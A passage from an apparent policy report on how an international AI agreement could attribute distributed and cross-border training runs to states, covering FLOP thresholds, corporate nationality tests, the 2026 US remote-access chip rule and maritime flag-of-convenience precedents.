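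Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight sites that exchanged results every 500 steps, which cut communication by a factor of 500. The model was slightly better at predicting text than one trained conventionally with the same time and computation. But it had only 150 million weights, and the largest model they tried had 400 million. Epoch AI cites later work in which going from one site to eight reduced performance as much as losing a third of the computation. It roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as many FLOP as a single site to produce an equally good model. A FLOP threshold would therefore treat a widely scattered run more strictly than a single-site run that produced an equally good model.

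*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's latest version, which also lets each site train at its own pace, without waiting for the others, while a central program merges whatever is ready. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

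### One company, several sites

A company with enough money can also build its own fiber network and keep exchanging gradients at every step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run of 5×10^28 FLOP across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Each exchange would take less than a quarter of a second. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

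That calculation doesn't require the sites to be in one country. A network of the same length could link several European states. An ocean would be a bigger obstacle, because the plan needs 6,000 terabits a second between neighboring sites and MAREA, a transatlantic cable, carries 200. However, the plan is for a model with 72 trillion weights. A model with one trillion, the size assumed earlier for the example run, would need only about 80 terabits a second to complete each exchange in the same time.

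Leading developers already use more than one data center for a single training run. Google reported that it trained Gemini Ultra across several of its data centers, as quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI, and the chip company Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-weight model between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another example. Microsoft plans a network for training across distant regions, although its Azure technology chief thought the sites would need to be fairly close together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*.

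No frontier training run is publicly known to have used sites in more than one country. That is weak evidence that none has, because developers seldom disclose where their sites are. Kryś and colleagues could not find the distances between the sites used for GPT-4.5 or Gemini 1.5. Still, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses until power runs out there, since each additional site requires more engineering work and another set of permits. A foreign site would probably also be subject to export rules.

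### Machines pooled over the internet

Smaller groups have trained across borders. Prime Intellect, an American startup, organized the INTELLECT-1 run in 2024 with chips from 30 providers. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in five countries on three continents, using up to 14 machines at once with eight H100 chips each. The machines trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, between exchanges of results. The developers also compressed the results, and together these measures cut communication by a factor of 400. The run took 42 days. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release*, the chips spent 96% of their time computing when all of them were in the United States and 83% when they were spread around the world.

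The largest pooled run in the table is Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) trained it with volunteers who earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200 chips. Participants exchanged results every 30 steps and compressed each update more than 146-fold, so they sent roughly 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full gradients at every step. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

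The table compares these runs with Consilience, which Nous Research trained on its Psyche network, and with Llama 2, which Meta trained conventionally. Lidin and colleagues measured the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. The FLOP figures use the earlier approximation based on weights and tokens.

| Model | Weights | FLOP | Machines | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
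| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6×10^22 | Approved providers in five countries | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 2.9×10^23 | Approved participants, over the internet | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8×10^23 | Open to anyone, over the internet | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 8.4×10^23 | Meta's own clusters | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2, a good model from 2023, on some tests and did worse on others, after training with less computation. The two models also used different training data, so the comparison shows only that pooling machines doesn't necessarily ruin a model. Another model, Consilience, did no better than guessing.

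The example run is about 420 times larger than Covenant-72B. Completing 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 1,600 machines, each with eight B200s running at 40% utilization, whereas an average of 17 participants contributed to each round of Covenant-72B's training.

Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest pooled runs used about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4, a frontier model from the American company xAI. It also found that the computation used in pooled runs had grown by a factor of about 20 a year since 2020, compared with about five for frontier training. If pooled runs kept growing at that rate, they would pass 10^26 FLOP within two years of Covenant-72B. Epoch AI doubts that the organizers can find enough machines to catch up with the frontier this decade.

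It estimates that a network as large as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could manage a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP, and that one with as much equipment as Bitcoin's could reach 3×10^27. The example run lies between the two, so the drafters of an agreement with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can probably concentrate on linked company sites for now, but they shouldn't assume that pooled runs will always stay below it. Pooled runs already matter at much lower thresholds, such as the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would cover all three pooled runs in the table.

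### Five ways to attribute a split run

Suppose the example run's developer, whose ultimate parent is in A, splits the 2×10^26 FLOP equally among data centers in V, W, X, Y and Z. Its engineers direct the run from an office in W. Suppose also that every state has joined the agreement. The table does not yet apply the reporting threshold.

| Attribution | Who counts the run? | Total counted |
|---|---|---|
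| In proportion to FLOP | V, W, X, Y and Z count 4×10^25 each | 2×10^26 |
| Wholly to the state with the largest share | Nobody, because all five are tied | 0 |
| Wholly to the state from which the developer directs it | W | 2×10^26 |
| Wholly to the developer's home state | A | 2×10^26 |
| Jointly to every host state | V, W, X, Y and Z count 2×10^26 each | 10^27 |

If the run is attributed to the state with the largest share, the developer can choose which state that is. By moving a little work from V to Z, it would make Z answerable for the whole run, even though Z hosted barely more than a fifth of the computing. The shares may also change during the run. In one of Google's experiments, Decoupled DiLoCo added up to 12 temporary sites to a base of four as spare chips became available. The state with the largest share in the first week of such a run might not have it in the last.

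Attributing the run to the state from which the developer directs it suits a duty to test the model, because the people who make the decisions are there. This rule is harder to apply if a team works from three countries, or if managers in A approve the plan and engineers in W carry it out. Attributing the run to the developer's home state has a similar advantage, and that state is less likely to change during the run, provided the agreement settles which company is the developer and what its nationality is.

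Joint attribution would exhaust five allowances for one run under a limit on total computation. It makes more sense for protecting the model from theft, because with DiLoCo each site holds a complete copy of the weights. A thief who broke into the data center in V would get the whole model, even though V hosted only a fifth of the training. (Some other methods divide the weights among machines, so that no participant has a full copy.)

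Splitting a run also weakens each host's power to stop it. In conventional training, if V cuts the power, all five sites stall until the developer reorganizes the run. Decoupled DiLoCo is designed to keep training when a site is lost. With that method, the other four sites could take on V's share, and the rest of the run would take about 25% longer. The argument for attributing a run to its host states because they control it is therefore weaker when the run is split, unless those states agree to act together.

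Attribution in proportion to FLOP is still the best of the five for a pledge to limit computation, because it avoids double counting. But it works only if the threshold doesn't also apply to each part separately.

### One threshold for the whole run

If each state applies the threshold only to the 4×10^25 FLOP performed on its own territory, none of the five reports anything. Splitting the run equally among three states would also keep each share below the threshold. A run the size of Grok 4's, about 5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's figures, could avoid reporting if it were split equally among six.

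Lowering the threshold for each state to 10^25 would catch this particular run, but a developer could respond by using more sites, and the states would have to examine many small runs. A better solution is to apply the threshold to the total first and divide the run afterwards. The agreement could say:

> A training run includes all computation that contributes to the same set of weights, wherever it takes place and whoever owns the machines. The threshold applies to the total.

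The total should include computing in states outside the agreement. If X, Y and Z had not joined, V and W would together account for only 8×10^25 FLOP, and counting only that computing would again put the run below the threshold. Under the wording above, V and W would each report their share and note that another 1.2×10^26 FLOP took place elsewhere.

This wording creates a duty that V can't perform alone, because its records don't show what happened in W. A developer might also conceal the connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to structuring in money laundering, which means making many small deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Kryś and colleagues suggest checking how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which addresses, but think this will be difficult unless cloud companies share information. INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only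 every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to hide a run could vary the interval.

*The Closing Window* (2026) lists other responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring starts, have internet providers look for suspicious traffic, or rely on intelligence agencies. These measures become more intrusive as the permitted clusters get smaller, and a skilled developer might evade the traffic monitoring. The whole-run threshold is still worth having because it makes concealment a breach, whereas separate thresholds would make it legal to split the run.

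### Records for dividing the count

To divide a declared run among themselves, the states need to know which sites took part and how much of the training each one did. The developer could obtain a single run number before training starts and give it to every operator. Each site would record this number, the type and number of chips, the hours they ran and the number of tokens they processed. The host states could combine the figures on a common reporting form.

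Token counts are useful because they don't require a guess about utilization. On the assumptions used earlier for a trillion-weight model, each of the five sites would process about 6.7 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 weights × 6.7×10^12 tokens ≈ 4×10^25 FLOP

The software may already produce most of this record. With Decoupled DiLoCo, each site continually sends the central program the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed since its last update. The developer would have to keep these messages and add up the counts by country. A host could then check the total against chip-hours from the operator, since a developer could understate the tokens as easily as the utilization.

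Some computation doesn't contribute to the finished model. The Covenant-72B training run averaged 24.4 active participants per round but used the work of only 16.9, leaving out almost a third of the submissions. The agreement has to specify whether this work counts. Counting it is simpler for host states, because they can see that the chips were running but not whether the organizer used the result.

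The central program needs little computing and runs on ordinary processors. If it ran in a sixth state, that state's share of the FLOP would round to zero, even though the machine there would hold the shared weights and coordinate every site. A reporting rule should therefore require the developer to give the program's location separately from the FLOP shares.

### Runs without a single developer

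INTELLECT-1 had one organizer and a known set of providers, so each attribution rule could at least be applied to it. But anyone could join Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants by their blockchain IDs, which can change hands and don't show where the machines are. To divide the run by territory, someone would have to match every ID to a location, and the participants might have no reason to help.

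Lidin and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Covenant AI, were still in charge of the run. They chose the model's design and training data, and changed the training settings when participation fell and progress slowed. A drafter could reasonably treat Covenant AI as the developer and attribute the run to its home state. The participants exchanged their updates through storage from the American company Cloudflare, so the United States might have been able to interrupt the run without finding every machine.

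A network could eventually train a model without a central server or organizer. Kryś and colleagues describe a design in which the machines assign work, check each other's results and merge the weights themselves. They knew of no training system that had fully achieved this by mid-2025, but some groups are trying to. If one succeeded, the nationality rule would have no company to apply to, and no one could identify a state that was directing the run. Host states could require every operator above a certain size to declare which runs it joins, but many participants might be too small. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its registration limit at 16 H100s. An INTELLECT-1 machine with eight H100s would be below that limit, and a Covenant-72B machine with eight B200s would be just above it.

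The parties could list such runs separately, as they do with fuel for international shipping, but they would still have no government to hold responsible for testing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically if this kind of training keeps scaling. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any improvement that helps the smaller networks. So the problem is more likely to arise first with models well behind the frontier.

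### What counts as training in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The model can generate the attempts in one place while the developer updates the weights in another. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines, and according to Epoch AI, the network that generated the attempts used four times as much computing as the machines that updated the weights.

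With the same ratio, V, W, X and Y could each use 4×10^25 FLOP to generate attempts while Z used 4×10^25 to update the weights. If training means only the updates, the run counts as 4×10^25 FLOP and is below the threshold, even when the threshold applies to the total across states. If training includes the attempts, the run counts as 2×10^26 FLOP and all five states have an equal share. The definition of a training run as the computation that produces or changes a model's weights supports either reading.

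An AI agreement should count the computing used to generate attempts, or developers could put most of a run outside it. But generating an attempt is the same kind of computing as answering a customer, so V could not distinguish the two by the chips' activity. A workable test would count computing if the developer used it to generate data for training a model. Ordinary customer use would not count, even if the developer later trained on some of the conversations.

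Computation used to generate training data is harder to attribute to a state when the data isn't made for a particular model. Prime Intellect organized SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate training data on many people's machines, and developers in several countries could use data of that kind. Counting the computation towards every model trained on the data would count it more than once, while leaving it out would encourage developers to generate data first and name the model afterwards. The agreement could count the computation in full when deciding whether each model passes the threshold, but only once against the allowance of the state where it took place.

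## Deciding a company's nationality

Attributing a training run to the developer's home state avoids dividing it among the states that host the data centers. But the agreement then has to specify which company counts as the developer and how to determine that company's nationality. If it leaves either question open, each government can choose the answer that suits it.

### Which company counts

A drafter could attribute a training run to a state through the nationality of any of four companies: the developer, the cloud customer that signs the rental contract, the operator or the chip vendor.

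The chip vendor is the easiest to rule out. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed processors in every AI project for which they had information about the chips. Attributing runs by vendor would therefore assign nearly all of them to the United States, whoever designed the model.

The cloud customer is often the developer, but not always. In the example run, the subsidiary from B signs the contracts while the parent's staff in A direct the training. A company could also rent machines to train a model for someone else. A duty to test the model would then fall on whoever signed the contract, even if they have no say over its release.

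Operators are more useful, because they have records and can cut off the machines. Richardson and colleagues suggest that governments use operators to keep records, check developers' claims and enforce rules. Their dataset of projects in 123 countries gives some idea of the effect of counting by operator. The American shares mentioned earlier, 18% of projects and 48% of investment value, rise to 27% and 56% among projects reported to involve AI. Chinese companies operate 8% of all projects and 5% of the value, but these figures are probably too low because data on China are scarce.

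The researchers combine the 48% with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. They conclude that the American government could have a legal claim over roughly three quarters of the total:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

These shares are very uncertain because projects with no identified operator account for 36% of the value outside the United States. If none of those operators are American, the American share of that value is 48%, and the worldwide share is 76%. If all of them are, the shares rise to 84% and 93%. Investment is also an imperfect proxy for computing capacity, since construction costs vary between countries and large buyers get discounts. The dataset includes planned projects, some of which may never open.

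Counting by operator would probably make the United States answerable for many runs by foreign developers, and an operator may know little about the model. It makes more sense to count by developer and use the operator to check the developer's figures.

### Four tests of nationality

Under the incorporation test, a company has the nationality of the state under whose law it was formed. Anyone can look this up in a register, and a company normally has only one such state. But the place of incorporation may have little to do with the business. Alibaba's listed parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, although its managers run it from China.

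The headquarters test bases nationality on where senior managers run the company. That place is closer to where people make decisions about a model, but harder to establish if the chief executive, the research team and the board are in different countries.

The ultimate parent test follows the chain of ownership to the company at the top, so a group cannot change which state a training run is attributed to by signing contracts through a different subsidiary. Because the parent also needs a nationality, the agreement has to combine this test with one based on place of incorporation or headquarters.

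Under the control test, a company takes the nationality of whoever can decide what it does. That could be a majority shareholder, a founder with extra votes or an investor with the right to appoint most of the board. This test best fits a pledge about decisions, but it is also the hardest to apply because the agreements that give someone control are often private.

A fixed ownership percentage is easier to check. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued an affiliates rule that uses one. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains that the rule extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company at least 50% owned by them, directly or indirectly. The rule adds blacklisted owners' shares together, so a company owned 30% by one blacklisted company and 25%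 by another would also be restricted.

The rule also applies to indirect ownership. If a blacklisted company owns 60% of a second company, which owns 50% of a third, the rule covers the third company too, even though the blacklisted company's economic interest in it is only 30%.

The affiliates rule concerns companies on American lists, not nationality, but an AI agreement could use the same method. The agreement would need a tiebreaker for a joint venture owned equally by companies from A and B, because its runs would count toward both states under a test of "at least 50%" and toward neither under a test of "more than 50%".

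### The Barcelona Traction judgment

The leading international judgment on corporate nationality, Barcelona Traction, favors the place of incorporation. The company was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911 to supply electricity in Spain. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its Spanish business came under new ownership. Belgium sued Spain at the International Court of Justice on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who it said owned most of the company.

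In 1970 the Court rejected the claim by 15 votes to 1. Spain's measures had been directed at the company, so the right to bring a claim belonged to the company's own state, Canada, where it was incorporated and had its registered office. The judges noted that some states also look for a link such as management or ownership, but found that states had not generally accepted any such test. They added that this company had other ties to Canada, since it had kept its accounts and share register there for decades.

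One of the Court's reasons applies directly to an AI agreement. Shares in a large company are often spread across many countries and change hands every day. If every shareholder's state could bring a claim, the other side would face several governments at once and could never be sure it had settled with all of them. A developer would have the same problem if each of its investors' home states could count its training runs.

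The judgment concerned diplomatic protection, a state's right to bring a claim when another state injures its national, so it doesn't tell drafters which test to use. States can choose a different test by treaty. For example, the 1965 convention that created the World Bank's center for investment disputes lets the parties agree to treat a locally incorporated company as foreign if foreigners control it.

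### Google DeepMind

The tests can point to different countries for Google DeepMind. DeepMind began as a London company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California. The combined laboratory has its headquarters in London, but its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is incorporated in Delaware and run from California.

| Test | Home state of Google DeepMind |
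|---|---|
| Incorporation | United Kingdom, if the British company counts as the developer |
| Headquarters of the laboratory | United Kingdom |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | United States |
| Control | United States |

The condition in the first row matters because the laboratory is a unit of a larger group, with staff on both sides of the Atlantic. If an American company in the group directs a run, even the incorporation test attributes that run to the United States. An agreement that attributed runs to "the developer's state of incorporation" would therefore need to specify how to identify which company in a group is the developer.

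The ultimate parent test avoids that inquiry, but it puts the United Kingdom at some disadvantage, because the country would count none of the laboratory's runs, even those that researchers in London designed. The British government could still use its territorial powers to regulate the researchers' work there, but the runs would count towards the American pledge.

### The American remote-access rule

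American export law now contains probably the most detailed nationality test for AI computing. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it as an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments. It adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of many civilian goods with military uses.

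National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) quotes the main provisions. A supplier needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if:

- the hardware is going to a data center outside the United States;
- the data center gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP), or will do so; and
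- the supplier knows this or is aware that it is highly probable.

The companies are those "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in" Macau or a country in Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargoes. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries on the list, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides license applications case by case.

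The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a listed country's company, so renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid it. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also covers remote access used to train or supply models for such companies. A data center therefore has to look for both the customer on the contract and the company that benefits, which may be different. Computing used only to run a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, is exempt if the exporter reports it. Systems that generate new content don't qualify.

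The rule adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing the customer's chips between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. A threshold for the whole training run would cover more, because it wouldn't depend on how sites are connected. Suppose a Chinese developer rented 300 B200 chips from each of five unrelated operators and combined the results every few hours. It is unclear whether its training software would make the five sites "linked". If not, each would be below the threshold.

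A supplier selling chips to a data center has to find out who the data center's tenants are. It should obtain the results of the data center's own checks, including whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the tenants. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know about the forbidden use until it resolves the doubt. BIS included ownership in these checks to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

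These checks are broader than the test for a license. A Chinese investor with 20% of a Singaporean company would show up in them, but the company's headquarters and ultimate parent could still be in Singapore. Lawyers' descriptions of the license test also vary. Jones Day includes companies that people or entities in the listed countries own or control, while the wording National Law Review quotes mentions only headquarters and the ultimate parent.

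**Existing services.** BIS treats a change to a forbidden use as a new transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. An operator would therefore need authorization to start renting its existing chips to Chinese companies above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers already doing this have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a license to continue.

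A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. This requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Suppliers that use this exemption must send BIS a monthly report naming the companies involved and their ultimate parents, with the quantity and TPP of the chips.

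The nationality of two different companies therefore matters. The license requirement for Malaysia depends on whether the company receiving the chips is American, while the one in section 744.24 depends on whether the company using them is Chinese. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that section 744.24 has no exception for American-run data centers. Microsoft could receive chips in Malaysia without a license under the five-country requirement, but it would need one under section 744.24 if it planned to rent them to Alibaba above the threshold.

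### The threshold in chips and FLOP

TPP measures a chip's speed, weighted by the size of the numbers it processes:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication and one addition, so the total operation rate is twice the multiply-accumulate rate. At the 16-bit peak given earlier, a B200 has a TPP of 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, so the threshold is equivalent to 334 B200s.

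The chip counts in the table come from National Law Review. The times assume 16-bit training at 40% utilization, as for the example run.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | About 10½ years |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | About 10½ years |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | About 10½ years |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | About 16 years |

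The B200 figure works out as follows:

10^26 ÷ (334 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3×10^8 seconds ≈ 10½ years

The B300 takes longer because its TPP is based on its 4-bit speed, which is higher than its 16-bit speed would suggest. TPP is therefore only a rough guide to how fast a cluster can train a model.

At these speeds, a cluster at the American threshold is far too small for a frontier run. The 1,600 eight-chip machines mentioned earlier, which could complete 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, have a combined TPP of roughly 460 million, almost 40 times the threshold. BIS set the threshold as a limit on renting to particular companies. It would be a poor choice for a pledge about frontier training, because governments would have to examine a great many customers who could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

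The TPP threshold measures the computing capacity available at a given moment, while the FLOP threshold measures how much computing a run has used. A host state can work out capacity from a list of chips before training starts, but it needs records of the run to learn the FLOP used. An agreement could use capacity to decide which developers have to keep records and FLOP to decide which runs count.

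### From headquarters to remote access

Since November 2023, BIS has looked past a company's place of incorporation by requiring licenses for certain chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed place. The regulation gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located abroad. A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the requirement by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

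In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip controls published that January. This left it unclear whether parts of the earlier controls were still in force. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied, including for subsidiaries outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

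The 50% affiliates rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November. The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) notes that the regulations already contained the text for restoring it. A drafter citing the 50% test as current American law would need to check whether BIS granted an extension.

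Meanwhile, Congress considered giving BIS clearer powers over rented computing. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled goods as well as their export. It had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

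### Legal authority and past rentals

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule, for two reasons. The agency had long advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed the new power.

The rule seems weakest on existing data centers. Shipping new chips is an ordinary export, so BIS can ask what the buyer will do with them. But no chips move when an operator in Johor signs a new tenant, so the agency has to treat the change of use as a transfer of the chips within Malaysia. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition a license under the 90-day provision would lift.

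The second objection is that the ban is retroactive. BIS now says that the 2023 requirement already applied if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than 50% of its computing power. It tells companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. National Law Review argues that the 2023 text didn't expressly cover rented computing and that companies had reason to think such rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable".

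BIS answers that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls", a phrase from the rule that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes via TechCrunch. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on chip sales. This explains well why the agency wanted the rule, since a Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips gets much the same benefit as one that buys them. But it doesn't show that Congress had already given BIS the power, or that an operator in 2024 could have known about the agency's later reading.

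Under an AI pledge based on company nationality, each home state would regulate its own developers. This is a much better established use of state authority than the US restrictions on which chips Chinese companies can rent from, say, a Malaysian operator. Those restrictions also depend on nationality, but the United States relies on the American technology in the chips to impose them, and few other governments could do the same.

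### Nationality as a basis for pledges

The nationality rule's main advantage is that it ties the duty to the people who decide whether to train and release a model. Moving the machines or splitting the training run among several countries doesn't change the attribution. The home state can order the developer to submit its plans before training, hand over test results afterwards or delay the release.

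The main weakness of attributing development by company nationality is verification, since the home state needs the host's consent to inspect machines abroad. The home state can demand records, but the developer wrote most of them. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host countries over its claims to American-run data centers.

The customer checks in the American rule suggest a partial remedy. A home state could require its developers to obtain records from every operator they use, and treat an undocumented run as above the threshold until the developer proves otherwise. This would give developers a reason to choose operators that keep good records. It wouldn't help much if a developer and an operator agreed to falsify the records.

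The American wording would need changing for a pledge, which has to identify one state. BIS only has to decide whether a company is connected with a listed country, so it can safely use two tests joined by "or". The table shows how different wordings would attribute the example run, assuming that the subsidiary has its own headquarters in B and that its parent in A owns all of it.

| Company and test | State that counts the run |
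|---|---|
| Company that signs the contracts, by incorporation | B |
| Company that signs the contracts, by headquarters | B |
| Company that signs the contracts, by headquarters or ultimate parent | A and B |
| Company that directs the run, by headquarters | A |
| Ultimate parent of the developer, by headquarters | A |
| Operator, by headquarters | E |

For a duty to test the model or stop the run, A is still the best choice, because the parent can overrule the subsidiary. B has a contract and a company register, which may be useful for obtaining documents but gives it little knowledge of the model. An agreement could express this as follows:

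> A training run counts towards the state where the developer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The developer is the company that designs and directs the run, even if another company signs the contracts or owns the machines.

The text should also define headquarters, for instance as the place where the parent's senior executives normally work, and name a fallback in case they work in several different states. The state of incorporation is a reasonable fallback because it is quick to check.

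E would count nothing under this wording, but it could still help A check the developer's training logs, which A can obtain. E can order its operator to provide a separate record of how many chips the developer used and for how long. If the logs showed 0.9×10^26 FLOP but the operator's chip-hours implied 2×10^26, A would have grounds to ask C and D for an inspection.

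## Companies that choose their home state, and the genuine-link test

A headquarters test works only if headquarters are hard to move. If relocating a few executives changes which state's pledge a training run counts towards, a developer can choose its home state. Shipowners have had a similar choice for about a century, and states have tried both to prevent it and to accommodate it.

### Flags of convenience

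A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, called the flag state. The flag state has to survey the ship, enforce safety rules on board and investigate serious accidents, wherever the ship sails. Some states run open registers, which accept foreign owners and require little other connection with the country. Critics call these flags of convenience, because an owner can choose one for its low taxes, cheap crews or lenient officials. The state earns fees and can have a company run the register for it, as Liberia does with a company in Virginia.

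*Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), gives figures for 1 January 2026 in deadweight tons, which measure how much a ship can carry.

| Largest flags | Million tons registered | Largest owners | Million tons owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | Greece | 397 |
| Panama | 350 | China | 377 |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | Japan | 243 |

The world total was about 2,500 million tons, so three small states registered more than two fifths of it. None of them was among the 35 largest ship-owning countries a year earlier, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). At that time, 70% of the world's tonnage sailed under a foreign flag. The share was 88% for Greek owners and 61% for Chinese owners.

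An AI agreement that attributed training by place of incorporation could have a similar result. A state with no AI researchers might be assigned more frontier training than any other because developers had incorporated there.

### The genuine link in law

The idea that nationality needs some substance behind it comes from a case about a person. Friedrich Nottebohm, a German businessman, had lived in Guatemala for decades when he acquired Liechtenstein's nationality in October 1939, a few weeks after the Second World War began. Liechtenstein waived its residence requirement and charged him a fee. Guatemala later treated him as an enemy alien and took his property, and Liechtenstein brought a claim on his behalf. In 1955 the International Court of Justice held that Guatemala did not have to recognize his new nationality for this purpose, because he had no real connection with Liechtenstein.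 (The Court declined to extend this reasoning to the company in Barcelona Traction.)

Article 91 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. The article doesn't define the link or specify what happens if there is none. Article 94 lists the flag state's duties, such as inspecting ships and making sure that crews are qualified. A state that thinks a flag state is neglecting these duties may report the facts to that state, which must then investigate.

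In 1986 governments negotiated a separate convention on ship registration that would have specified some of what the link requires. Flag states would have had to involve their own nationals in owning or crewing the ships, and to ensure that someone within reach of their courts was answerable for each ship. To enter into force, the convention needed 40 states with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage to join. Fewer than 20 did, so it never entered into force.

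The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea then had to interpret Article 91, which does not define "genuine link". In 1997 Guinea seized the *Saiga*, a tanker that had been selling fuel to fishing boats off the Guinean coast. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but its owner was a Cypriot company, its manager was in Scotland and its officers were Ukrainian. Guinea argued that without a genuine link it could disregard the flag. The Tribunal rejected this argument in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999), holding that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively and gives other states no grounds for challenging a registration.

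In *M/V Virginia G* (2014), a case about a Panamanian tanker that Guinea-Bissau had seized, the Tribunal went further. It held that the link consists of the effective control a state must exercise over a ship after registering it, and is not a condition the state must meet before granting its flag.

Under this reading, the requirement does little to constrain a state that sells its flag. But letting any government dismiss another's registration would be worse, because some ships would then have no nationality and no state would be responsible for them. An AI agreement could avoid both problems by specifying which state is responsible when the link is missing.

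### Inspection in port

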